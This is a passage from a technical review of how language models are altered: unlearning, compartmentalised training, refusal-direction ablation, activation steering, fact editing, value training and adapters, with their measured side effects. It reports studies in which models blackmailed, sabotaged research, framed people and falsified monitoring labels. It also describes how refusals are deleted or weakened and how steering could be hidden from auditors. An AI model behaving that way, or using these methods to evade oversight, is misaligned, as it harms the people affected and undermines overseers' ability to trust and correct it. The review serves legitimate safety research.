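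That experiment used a model with 800 million weights. Roland and colleagues trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. With a subject's module switched off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on filtered data, both before and after brief fine-tuning. An unlearning method they applied after training looked effective until fine-tuning reversed most of its effect. They compared five versions of the model, which GRAM produced with one training run and filtering would need five to produce. GRAM's four modules can also be switched on or off in any combination, which gives 16 possible versions.

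GRAM removed knowledge more effectively than filtering when half the training data had no labels. With the relevant modules off, it predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. In tests with complete labels, on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, turning the module off left larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

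The attacker in the experiments had only about half a million tokens per subject, so a better-equipped one would recover more. Nobody knows yet how well the compartments survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic collaborated on the research but had not applied GRAM to its production models when it came out in July 2026.

### Entanglement and damage

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning one kind of knowledge damages other knowledge when a model stores the two in overlapping ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this with gradient masking in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models with 254 million weights each on Wikipedia, masking gradients during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. With more masking, the models' activations on biology text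 became more distinct from those on other text. They then left the biology compartment in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model.

For a fair comparison, damage to other subjects was measured when every model had become worse at predicting biology text by the same amount. With a form of gradient ascent and with representation misdirection, the least entangled models had about a quarter as much damage as the model without masking. With the method from Siddiqui and colleagues, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error overlapped.

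Earlier studies changed the data or the unlearning method, which left other explanations open. Wybitul and colleagues changed only how they trained the model, so their results are better evidence that entanglement itself causes damage. They acknowledge that masking may also alter other properties of a model. Whether the cause is entanglement or one of these other properties, a developer's training choices can make an overseer's later deletions more or less harmful.

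### Who can make a removal last

An overseer who can only zero weights in a finished model can't filter its training data, distil it or build compartments into it. The overseer will usually depend on the developer for a removal that resists retraining, and the developer can also add things to the model. The developer could honour a request to leave out one subject and still choose every other document in the training data.

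Compartments could make a deletion-only rule more practical. An overseer who may only switch off four GRAM modules can choose among just 16 combinations, and can't directly delete the model's refusals unless the developer has put them in a module. But the developer decides which compartments exist and which texts go into them. A developer who set aside a compartment for criticism of the ruling party would let overseers censor the model cleanly and durably.

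The deleted material may also survive in another copy of the model. Shilov and colleagues see it as a benefit that one training run can produce a knowledgeable model for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. Roland and colleagues suggest giving only vetted laboratories access to advanced virology capabilities, and found that turning a module back on restores the ability. A corrupt developer or ministry could use the same arrangement to keep the full model and leave the public with the censored one.

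Distillation might help overseers deal with a dishonest developer. A student model that starts from random weights learns from its teacher's outputs, so it may not pick up a planted loyalty that never shows in those outputs. Lee has speculated that distillation could also help with models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, but these experiments didn't test that. If the developer refused to cooperate, overseers would need the authority and computing power to train a new model themselves, which would also let them add whatever they liked to it.

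## Measured side effects of removal

A removal that lasts may still change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Tests of general knowledge can miss this, because a model can keep its abilities and yet make different choices. The clearest measurements come from "abliterated" models, whose refusal direction has been deleted. People publish these models as "uncensored" and advertise the deletion as surgical. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether abliteration changes anything besides refusal.

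### Stock forecasts from models that no longer refuse

Fafuła needed a task in which refusal plays no part, so each model took the role of a fund's research director and predicted whether a company's shares would rise or fall. Every model first read the same briefs from four analysts and the same transcript of a debate. The four models were Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, and an edited copy of each. Each model made five forecasts a week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 forecasts across the four models.

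The original models refused none of their 10,800 forecasts, so the deletion had no refusals to remove. A consistent difference between an original and its edited copy is therefore a side effect. Weekly share price movements are close to a coin flip, so such a difference probably reflects the model's inclinations rather than its skill.

| Change after deletion | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that predict a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
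| 95% confidence interval for that change | 8.5 to 16.0 | 5.0 to 9.7 |
| Average stated confidence (from 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |

The last row comes from a sentence in which each model had to argue against its own forecast. The edited models' versions were longer but had fewer words such as "risk" and "doubt".

The market's rise over the period can't explain the edited models' extra optimism, because each had the same evidence as its original. Even in weeks when the market fell, the gap was 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Lost ability is also an unlikely explanation, because every answer followed the required format and the edited Qwen did as well as its original on every instruction-following check. The edited Gemma did slightly worse than its original on one check.

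No model beat the market, but the deletion changed the risks of following Gemma's advice. For the 20 largest companies, following the original model's forecasts earned almost nothing on average in either rising or falling weeks. Following the edited model's forecasts gained 0.57% in rising weeks and lost 0.61% in falling ones.

### How far the forecasting study reaches

Fafuła preregistered three predictions, recording them before collecting the data, and only the predicted rise in optimism occurred. The second prediction was that the original models would state a confidence of 0.45 or less more often than the modified ones, but all four models almost never did. The third was that deletion would reduce expressions of doubt. Fafuła had planned to choose in advance which words to count but chose them only afterwards, and the result depends on that choice. With concessive words such as "although"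 included, expressed doubt rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen.

The findings on words of doubt, length and confidence are therefore exploratory, and other researchers would need to confirm them on new data. Gemma's average confidence also changed very little, although the share of its forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. The modified model was no less decisive, since its repeated forecasts agreed with one another about as often as the original's did.

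Huihui-ai made both edited models, so differences between makers can't explain why confidence moved in opposite directions. Fafuła concludes that the same deletion interacts differently with different models. This is plausible, but huihui-ai hasn't fully published its procedure, so the two edits may have differed in strength or included something besides deletion. Another maker's versions might behave differently. The study also didn't test models with an unrelated direction removed, so it's unclear whether the optimism comes from losing refusal in particular or from almost any edit of similar size. All the forecasts were in Polish and came from one role.

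Small technical differences are easy to mistake for side effects. In Fafuła's first run, the edited Gemma had an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original model's file. An earlier pilot had compared models compressed with different tools and seemed to show that deletion removes low confidence, but the clean comparison showed the reverse for Gemma.

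### Directions that carry more than one thing

A direction estimated from two sets of examples captures every consistent difference between them, including ones the researcher didn't intend. In the earlier toy model, the first number stands for sentiment. Suppose the second stands for arithmetic, and the favourable examples happened to contain more sums than the hostile ones. The estimated direction might then be (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). Deleting it from the activation (3, 4) leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which removes most of the arithmetic and turns the sentiment slightly hostile.

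In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) found that one model's refusal direction overlapped with its directions for logic and coding, with cosine similarities of about −0.22 and 0.18. Unrelated directions have a similarity of 0, and directions along the same line have a similarity of 1 or −1. Cristofano then took the refusal directions of five models and, before deleting them, removed what they shared with directions for various abilities and writing styles.

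Cristofano measured side effects by comparing the probabilities that the original and edited models gave to the next word of ordinary text. On Qwen3-VL-4B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 2.088 after ordinary deletion and 0.044 after cleaning, although both versions had stopped refusing the test requests. On Ministral-3B, ordinary deletion caused little drift, and cleaning reduced the divergence from 0.097 to 0.018. Much of the drift therefore seems to come from a badly estimated direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

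These are indirect measures. Cristofano reports how well the cleaned models predict text about maths and code, but does not test whether they can still solve problems, and gives no such figures for ordinary deletion. Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that limiting this kind of drift did not limit the loss of ability. Cleaning also protects only what researchers think to list, and researchers trying to protect logic and coding would have little reason to include optimism about share prices.

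Even a perfectly estimated direction may overlap with others. Ronchetti (2026) points out in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* that a network stores far more features than its activations have dimensions, so features have to share neurons. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If a model fits three into that plane, spaced 120° apart, deleting one shortens each of the other two by 13% and leaves them pointing in opposite directions. The gradient-masking experiment by Wybitul and colleagues supports the link between overlap and damage.

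Unlearning by further training can also affect more than its target, because it penalises ordinary words along with the forbidden ones. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", about a French teacher murdered in 2020. Only the name and "killed" relate to the target, but the training also disrupts how the model uses "when", "did" and "get". In the cases of collapse the paper examines, the model ignored the whole prompt and wrote nonsense.

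### Later layers that compensate

The rest of a model can also respond to a deletion. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads, the parts that make up such a layer. Their measure uses the score a model gives to the correct next word:

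self-repair = (change in the score) − (change in the head's direct contribution to it)

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other parts of the model have compensated for more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found that models of several families and sizes compensate for the removal of an attention head. This self-repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, but sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the word better without the head. A simple rescaling step may account for 30% of the repair. Removing a head usually shrinks the activations, and scaling them back to a standard size amplifies whatever remains.

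Ahmad and colleagues argue that when a model seems to repair itself after a deletion, often other components have just stopped opposing the deleted one. Suppose one component adds 5 to a word's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 2. Deleting the first also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten attention heads one at a time, the opposition from other heads nearly disappeared. Certain backup heads also contributed more after full deletion, but not when the researchers cut only the backup heads' direct input from the deleted heads, which suggests that the compensation runs through several components.

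Because of self-repair, an overseer who deletes a component and sees little change may wrongly conclude that the component didn't matter, or that the unwanted behaviour came from somewhere else.

### Knowledge with harmless and harmful uses

More precise targeting can't fully solve the problem of deciding what to remove, because some knowledge has both harmless and harmful uses. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned how to make biological weapons and is then asked whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is a medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon, so it isn't clear whether the question belongs in the forget set or the retain set.

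Bogen and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to turn an aim such as removing "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" into a task for an algorithm. Barez and colleagues add that a harmful ability can come from combining individually harmless pieces of knowledge. Deleting enough pieces to prevent every dangerous combination could also remove a good deal of ordinary chemistry or biology knowledge.

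Hu and colleagues tested whether terms from the forget set disturb a model's answers to harmless questions. They replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with one of these terms, so that an algebra question might offer "Mpro", a viral enzyme, as an answer. This doesn't change the correct answer, but the accuracy of a model unlearned by representation misdirection fell from 61% to 50%. The swap hardly affected models unlearned by the other methods they reported. In another example, a model unlearned by gradient ascent could still roughly state Euler's theorem, but not when the same prompt also contained a question about norovirus.

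Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, measured the boundary more directly, with 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same concepts, such as encryption or social engineering. They fine-tuned models on answers to both kinds of request and then had the models unlearn the harmful ones. Another model rated the results for harmfulness and helpfulness, and the difference between the two ratings shows how well a model separates the uses. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

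| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Both, then representation misdirection | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Both, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The first row suggests that a model can separate the two uses much better than current unlearning methods do. Training the model to refuse, an additive method, also beat every unlearning method, though Kale and Harris didn't test whether the model still had the harmful ability after this training. Their pairs leave out catastrophic subjects such as bioterrorism, and different models wrote the harmful and harmless answers, so differences in style may have made the answers easier to tell apart.

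Ronchetti tried to stop unlearning from changing how a model processes harmless questions in the same field as the hazardous material. On four small models, hazardous knowledge and general knowledge still tended to fall together. One version of the method cut Granite 4.2's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 38% to 28%, close to guessing, but its MMLU score also fell, from 52% to 32%. Qwen3.5 kept its general knowledge and complied with far fewer harmful requests, but its WMDP score barely changed, so it had mostly become more likely to refuse. Ronchetti also reports almost perfect "accuracy" on harmless questions, but this measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even if it is wrong.

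A low WMDP score can mean that a model has lost only dangerous knowledge, or that it has also lost much of its other knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) makes the same point after finding a clear trade-off in its own tests between making a model forget and keeping it useful.

### Damage to other safeguards

Removing dangerous knowledge may also weaken safeguards that depend on it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities in detail and so fails to recognise or avoid them in new code. They also warn that a model without one route to a dangerous chemical might find another that is harder to detect. These are mostly arguments about what could happen rather than measured effects.

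Removing one safeguard can weaken others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used unlearning to make models refuse less often on a single topic. When they reduced Mistral 7B's refusals of general safety requests, its refusal rate also fell from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity requests and from 96.5% to 39.5% on a test of religious bias. Its MMLU score fell by only about one point, so a test of general knowledge would barely have detected the damage. Fine-tuning on compliant answers, an additive method, caused similar damage.

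How far the side effects spread depended on the target topic. When Mushtaq and colleagues targeted cybersecurity instead, refusals on general safety requests fell from 94% to 64%, but refusals on the bias test barely changed. In the model's activations, general safety overlapped with all the other topics, while cybersecurity overlapped mainly with general safety. An auditor might therefore be able to use these overlaps to predict which safeguards are at risk before approving a deletion, though this evidence comes from only two target topics.

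Adding examples of refusals on the other topics to the retain set fully restored Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity but brought its refusals on the bias test back to only 56.5%. Repeated deletions may make such losses worse. Barez and colleagues note that each new unlearning request starts from a model already degraded by earlier requests, so an overseer who compares the model only with its previous version could approve many small losses that add up to a large one.

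## Measured side effects of steering, editing and value training

Additive interventions also change behaviour outside their target. Steering a model toward one behaviour typically shifts more than twenty others, and steering toward a harmless goal can weaken the model's refusals. Value training, by contrast, often improves the model's behaviour in situations like those in its training data but hardly at all elsewhere. An overseer can switch off some additions while the model runs, but others become part of the weights.

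### Steering one behaviour and scoring 67

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 67 behaviours, such as giving examples, showing empathy and refusing risky requests. They used about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour, with one prompt in each pair encouraging it and the other discouraging it. In each of the three open models they tested, between 47 and 52 directions reliably changed their target behaviour. The side effects below come from those directions.

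For each direction, they steered the model at five strengths on 96 prompts, which ranged from vague requests to borderline-harmful ones, and collected four answers per prompt at each strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4. To find out how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores on each prompt and averaged the slopes to get M_ij. The side effect is

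Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

where w_i is the width of the range of strengths. Suppose the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average slope is 5 points per unit. Then Δ is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, so the score rises by 0.2 points from one end of the range to the other.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
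| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Steering in a random direction at 7.5 times the usual strength moved scores by only about 0.007 points. The side effects therefore seem to come from what the directions represent, not from disturbing the model in general. This check covered only six entries of the matrix and one random seed, but Fafuła's study of share forecasts had no check of this kind.

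The ranges of strengths included negative values, so the study measured suppression as well as amplification. But it fitted only one slope to each pair across the whole range, which can't show whether suppression or amplification does more damage. Ong and colleagues tested whether a straight line was a reasonable fit. It failed in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but adding a curve improved the fit only slightly. Within these ranges, suppressing a behaviour therefore has side effects about as large as amplifying it, but roughly opposite in direction. If a rule let overseers only suppress behaviours, their steering would still affect the model's other behaviours.

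The side effects are less varied than their number suggests. A single pattern, ranging from elaborate to terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation. A model steered to take more initiative also gives more examples and explains more, which few people would call damage. But removing this pattern leaves about half of the individual side effects largely unchanged, and on the two Gemma models most of the effect on safety behaviours lies outside it.

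The number of side effects also varies widely with the behaviour being steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9. The largest side effect on that model occurred when Ong and colleagues steered it to explain its policies more clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

All these figures rely on scores given by a model. A second model from a different family ranked the answers in nearly the same order. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the first model's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed closely enough to meet the study's own standard on only four. The direction of a side effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

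### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues found that steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these, and most of these results held up when the team retested them.

This is a problem for a popular safety check that treats low cosine similarity between two directions as a sign that steering along one won't affect the other. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so its prediction must be wrong for one half of every reversed pair. In the experiments, it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five refinements explained 23%. Directions more similar to the refusal direction also didn't have a more positive effect on refusal. Auditors should therefore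 be wary of relying on cosine similarity alone, although Mushtaq and colleagues' results were more encouraging.

Ong and colleagues' alternative takes account of what the model does with the added direction. From ordinary, unsteered answers, they fit a matrix W that predicts how activations at the steered layer will appear a few layers later. They also fit a probe r_j, a vector that reads the strength of behaviour j from those later activations. The forecast for steering along v_i is

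forecast = (Wv_i)·r_j

Suppose v = (1, 0) and r = (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, which suggests suppression. But if the layers in between turn v into Wv = (0.6, 0.8), the forecast becomes −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, which means amplification.

Fitting these parts takes about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers, while measuring the whole matrix takes about 128,000 steered ones. Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, the forecaster got the direction of the side effect right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

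The forecaster's advantage over cosine similarity is less clear. Cosine similarity was right on 66% to 75% of its strongest predictions, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. The forecaster was better at ranking side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect. It also works for behaviours that nobody has found a way to steer.

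The forecast's strongest predictions included only about a fifth of the largest side effects. The best predictor of a side effect's size was how easily the behaviour changes regardless of what is steered, and measuring this requires steering the model many times. An overseer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but a forecast of no large side effects would be weak evidence that a direction is safe.

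### Harmless steering that weakens refusal

Steering a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its safeguards. Ong and colleagues cite four studies that between them report weaker safety behaviour, such as refusal, after steering toward harmless compliance or a particular style of output (Korznikov et al., 2025; Siu et al., 2025; Li et al., 2026; Xiong et al., 2026, *Steering Externalities*).

A likely reason is that the direction separating the examples from ordinary compliance will partly be the refusal direction in reverse if those examples include refusals. Cleaning the direction, as Cristofano did before deleting refusal, may help less with steering. Ong and colleagues cite Bhandari and colleagues (2026), who made directions for personality traits perpendicular to one another and found that the traits still interfered with each other.

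An overseer could miss this damage even when looking for it. Ong and colleagues used borderline-harmful prompts to test whether a model refuses plain requests. They didn't test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and Xiong and colleagues found that benign steering raised the risk from jailbreaks in particular. A dishonest overseer could also weaken refusals on purpose while claiming to make a model more helpful, and an auditor would struggle to tell this from an accident.

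### Traits that steering brings out

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested which of 53 traits steering could strengthen in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They used only positive steering strengths, and a judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10.

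The largest gains were in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. By contrast, all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged ten of 17 traits undesirable in a clinician, including premature reassurance and inappropriate intimacy. None of these was natural in either model, but steering could bring out most of them.

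Steering seems better at adding faults than virtues, partly because scores are capped at 100. A model that already scores 90 for empathy can gain at most 10 points. The finding matters more for abuse, because it shows that anyone who can steer a model can still easily bring out many unwanted traits after post-training.

A model's refusals don't reliably prevent people from steering it toward a harmful trait. Zeng and colleagues couldn't compute a steering direction for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples they needed. They took the direction from a fine-tuned version instead, and it worked in the original model. The refusals that remained appeared in the original model's written reasoning.

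They also added two directions at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. In some pairs of steerable traits, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. This never happened when one of the two was natural. Both directions were added at full strength, so the combined push may have been too strong for some pairs. Either way, an overseer who has only tested two directions separately doesn't know what they will do together.

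### Rewriting a stored fact

To edit a fact, researchers first have to find where the model retrieves it. A common method is to run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", record its activations, and run it again with noise added to "Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the recorded activations one place at a time. If restoring a layer's activations brings back "Paris", that layer probably helps to retrieve the fact.

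The edit changes the weight matrix's output for the Eiffel Tower's key. For another subject whose key has the same length, the output changes by that amount times the cosine similarity of the two keys. If the Louvre's key had a similarity of 0.6, the Louvre would get 60% of the push toward Rome. An unrelated subject with a similarity of 0.1 would get 10%, which may be too little to change any answer.

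These small shifts add up. Suppose an overseer makes 100 edits of similar size, and one subject that was not edited has a similarity of 0.1 to every edited key. If the edits push in unrelated directions, the shifts partly cancel, and their total is about √100 × 0.1 = 1, as large as a deliberate edit. If they all push the same way, the total is 100 × 0.1 = 10, or ten times as large as a deliberate edit. Rewriting 100 facts to flatter the same politician would produce a total closer to 10.

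AlphaEdit keeps its updates away from the keys of protected facts, which can increase interference with unprotected ones. Let k, the edited fact's key, have length 1, let D be the intended change in its output, and let p be the part of k that lies outside the protected directions. An exact edit then requires the update Dpᵀ / (pᵀp). If p has length 0.1, this update is ten times as large as the ordinary one. The outputs for protected facts don't change, but the output for an unprotected fact with a length-1 key along p changes ten times as much as the edited fact's output.

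An overseer can use either method to insert a false or harmful claim as easily as a correction. A test of general knowledge is unlikely to include the one subject that changed. However, an auditor who has both versions of the weights can easily recognise a single edit because, unlike fine-tuning, it leaves a simple trace. The difference between the old and new matrices is one column multiplied by one row, and the row is the key k (or p with AlphaEdit), up to scale. The auditor can then run many names through the model to see which one produces that key.

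Edits carry over poorly to related tasks, so an overseer who wants a falsehood to affect a model's reasoning would probably train the model on invented documents instead, as Slocum and colleagues did.

### Teaching reasons and drilling cases

Developers want the effects of value training to spread. Nobody can list every situation in which a model might misbehave, so training on some of them has to improve behaviour in the rest. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with three fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before any extra training, the model did so in 22% of runs.

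| Extra training | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on the advice took 3 million tokens, against 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas. The advice was also much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where training on test-like dilemmas had not substantially improved results.

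Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can do harm by making the test useless for predicting how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with newer methods, so an overseer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the training had succeeded.

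Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating it. Their results support this, but the quality of the answers may matter as much as whether they explain or demonstrate good behaviour. When Claude produced the advice, it rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

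The added values also depend partly on the role the model is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. Even after training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Values tied to one character may weaken when a user assigns the model another character.

Studies disagree on whether such values survive further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of a smaller Claude model on the documents and found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results for midtraining, an additional stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model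 behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

Differences in later training may explain part of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's reasoning training may not have reinforced what its documents taught. The two groups also used different models, documents and tests, so an overseer who adds values early can't assume those values will last.

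Experience with deployed models gives more reason for caution. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. This ability makes it harder to check whether a model acts on a value or has only learned what to say. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AIs and coached whistleblowers.

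Poor generalisation both hinders and helps a corrupt overseer. A model drilled to praise a leader in interviews may not favour the leader when it writes code or sorts job applications. But the overseer could also try the more effective method of teaching the model why the leader deserves its loyalty. Kutasov and colleagues tested this method only with good values, but it has no obvious feature that would prevent its use with bad ones.

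### Adapters with adjustable strength

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) used adapters to add values to models with up to 8 billion weights. Each adapter changes a weight matrix from W to W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. A rank-4 change to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

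They adapted Kutasov and colleagues' recipe to generate about 18,000 pieces of advice and stories based on Claude's constitution. They also generated a control set from a handbook about careful work that said nothing about values. After training one adapter on each set, they subtracted the control from the constitutional one:

new weights = W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

Here C stands for the constitution, K for the control handbook and α for the strength. If training on the constitution raises a weight by 0.05 and training on the handbook raises it by 0.03, the combined adapter raises it by 0.02 at α = 1. The subtraction is meant to cancel changes that come from the documents' format and style and keep those that come from the values.

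The control adapter made the main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even though it was trained on harmless advice and stories about careful work. The model also refused fewer harmless requests, so it seems to have become more compliant in general. This resembles the damage that harmless steering does to refusal, and it means a developer can weaken safeguards by training on text that no inspector would object to.

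The constitutional adapter raised the rate of successful defence against multi-turn jailbreaks by about 15 percentage points, even though the training text contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks. Relative to the control, the gain was about 30 points, more than three times the gain from steering toward refusal. In simulated office tasks, these adapters almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information. The effects were generally smaller and less consistent on three other model families.

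System prompts worked about as well as the adapters against simple jailbreaks. But when Lowet and Kurzeja put long stretches of harmless text between the instructions and the attack, the prompts stopped working and eventually did worse than no instructions. The adapters kept working because they act on every word the model reads.

At normal strength, the adapters also increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, about as much as steering toward refusal did. They lowered scores on coding and software tool use but barely affected general knowledge or mathematics. The control adapter reduces refusals, so subtracting it probably increases them. This may explain some of the stronger defence, but it can't explain all of it, because against multi-turn attacks the subtracted adapter gave a better trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests than refusal steering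 did at every strength tested.

Because α can take any value, a company could use a low setting for most users and raise it when a monitor detects repeated jailbreak attempts. Lowet and Kurzeja found that both the protection and the needless refusals changed smoothly with α, so the company could predict how many more needless refusals a higher setting would cause. They assume that the company controls the running model, and they didn't test attackers who have the adapter's weights and can optimise against them.

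### Undoing an addition

How easily an overseer can reverse an addition depends on where it is stored.

| Addition | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Stop adding the direction | Steered answers earlier in the conversation |
| Separate adapter | Set α to 0 | Answers written with the adapter on |
| Fact edit | Subtract the stored change | Errors in later edits |
| Training on documents or examples | Return to a saved copy | Nothing, but later training is lost |

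Steering and separate adapters leave the original weights unchanged, so they have no side effects on new conversations once the operator turns them off. In a conversation already under way, the model's earlier output stays in the context and may keep influencing it. Ablation applied while the model runs is just as easy to stop, so this reversibility is an advantage of intervening at run time rather than of adding something.

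A single fact edit is also exactly reversible if the overseer has kept a record of the change. In a series of edits, removing an earlier one can make later ones inaccurate. Suppose edit 3 shifted the output for the subject of edit 5 by a small amount s, and edit 5 then set that output to its new value, taking s into account. Removing edit 3 also removes s, which leaves the output for edit 5 wrong by s. The overseer would have to redo the later edits or accept the errors.

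When an addition is made by training, later training can change the same weights again, so subtracting a stored copy of the original change may not undo the addition. McKinney and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to reverse deletions by adding a stored change. The safe way to undo the addition is to reload the model from before it was made and repeat everything done since, which can be expensive for a large model.

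Easy reversal also helps people who want to hide an intervention. An operator could steer a model in a politician's favour for most users and turn the steering off whenever an auditor connects. The weights would still match the approved version exactly. To catch this, the auditor would need a trustworthy record of every steering direction and adapter used for each request, and the strength of each.

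## Experiments that remove and add on the same model

Most of the side effects described so far come from studies that either removed something or added something. These studies used different models and tests, so comparing their results can't establish which kind of change does less harm. A few studies have done both to the same model. The most detailed one used an unlearning method and found that training a model to forget hazardous knowledge can also change how truthful it is and which requests it refuses.

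### An unlearning method with a choice of target

Representation misdirection is an unlearning method that usually pushes a model's activations on the forget set (the data to be unlearned) toward a random vector. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced the random vector with the direction of a concept, such as truthfulness. They found each direction by training a simple classifier on the model's activations, for example to tell true answers from false ones.

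They compared two versions of the method. Let h be the original model's activations on a text, h′ the activations of the model in training, and v the concept's direction, with length 1. The additive version minimises

L = E_F‖h′ − (h + cv)‖² + λE_R‖h′ − h‖²

and the ablative version minimises

L = E_F‖h′ − (h − c(h·v)v)‖² + λE_R‖h′ − h‖²

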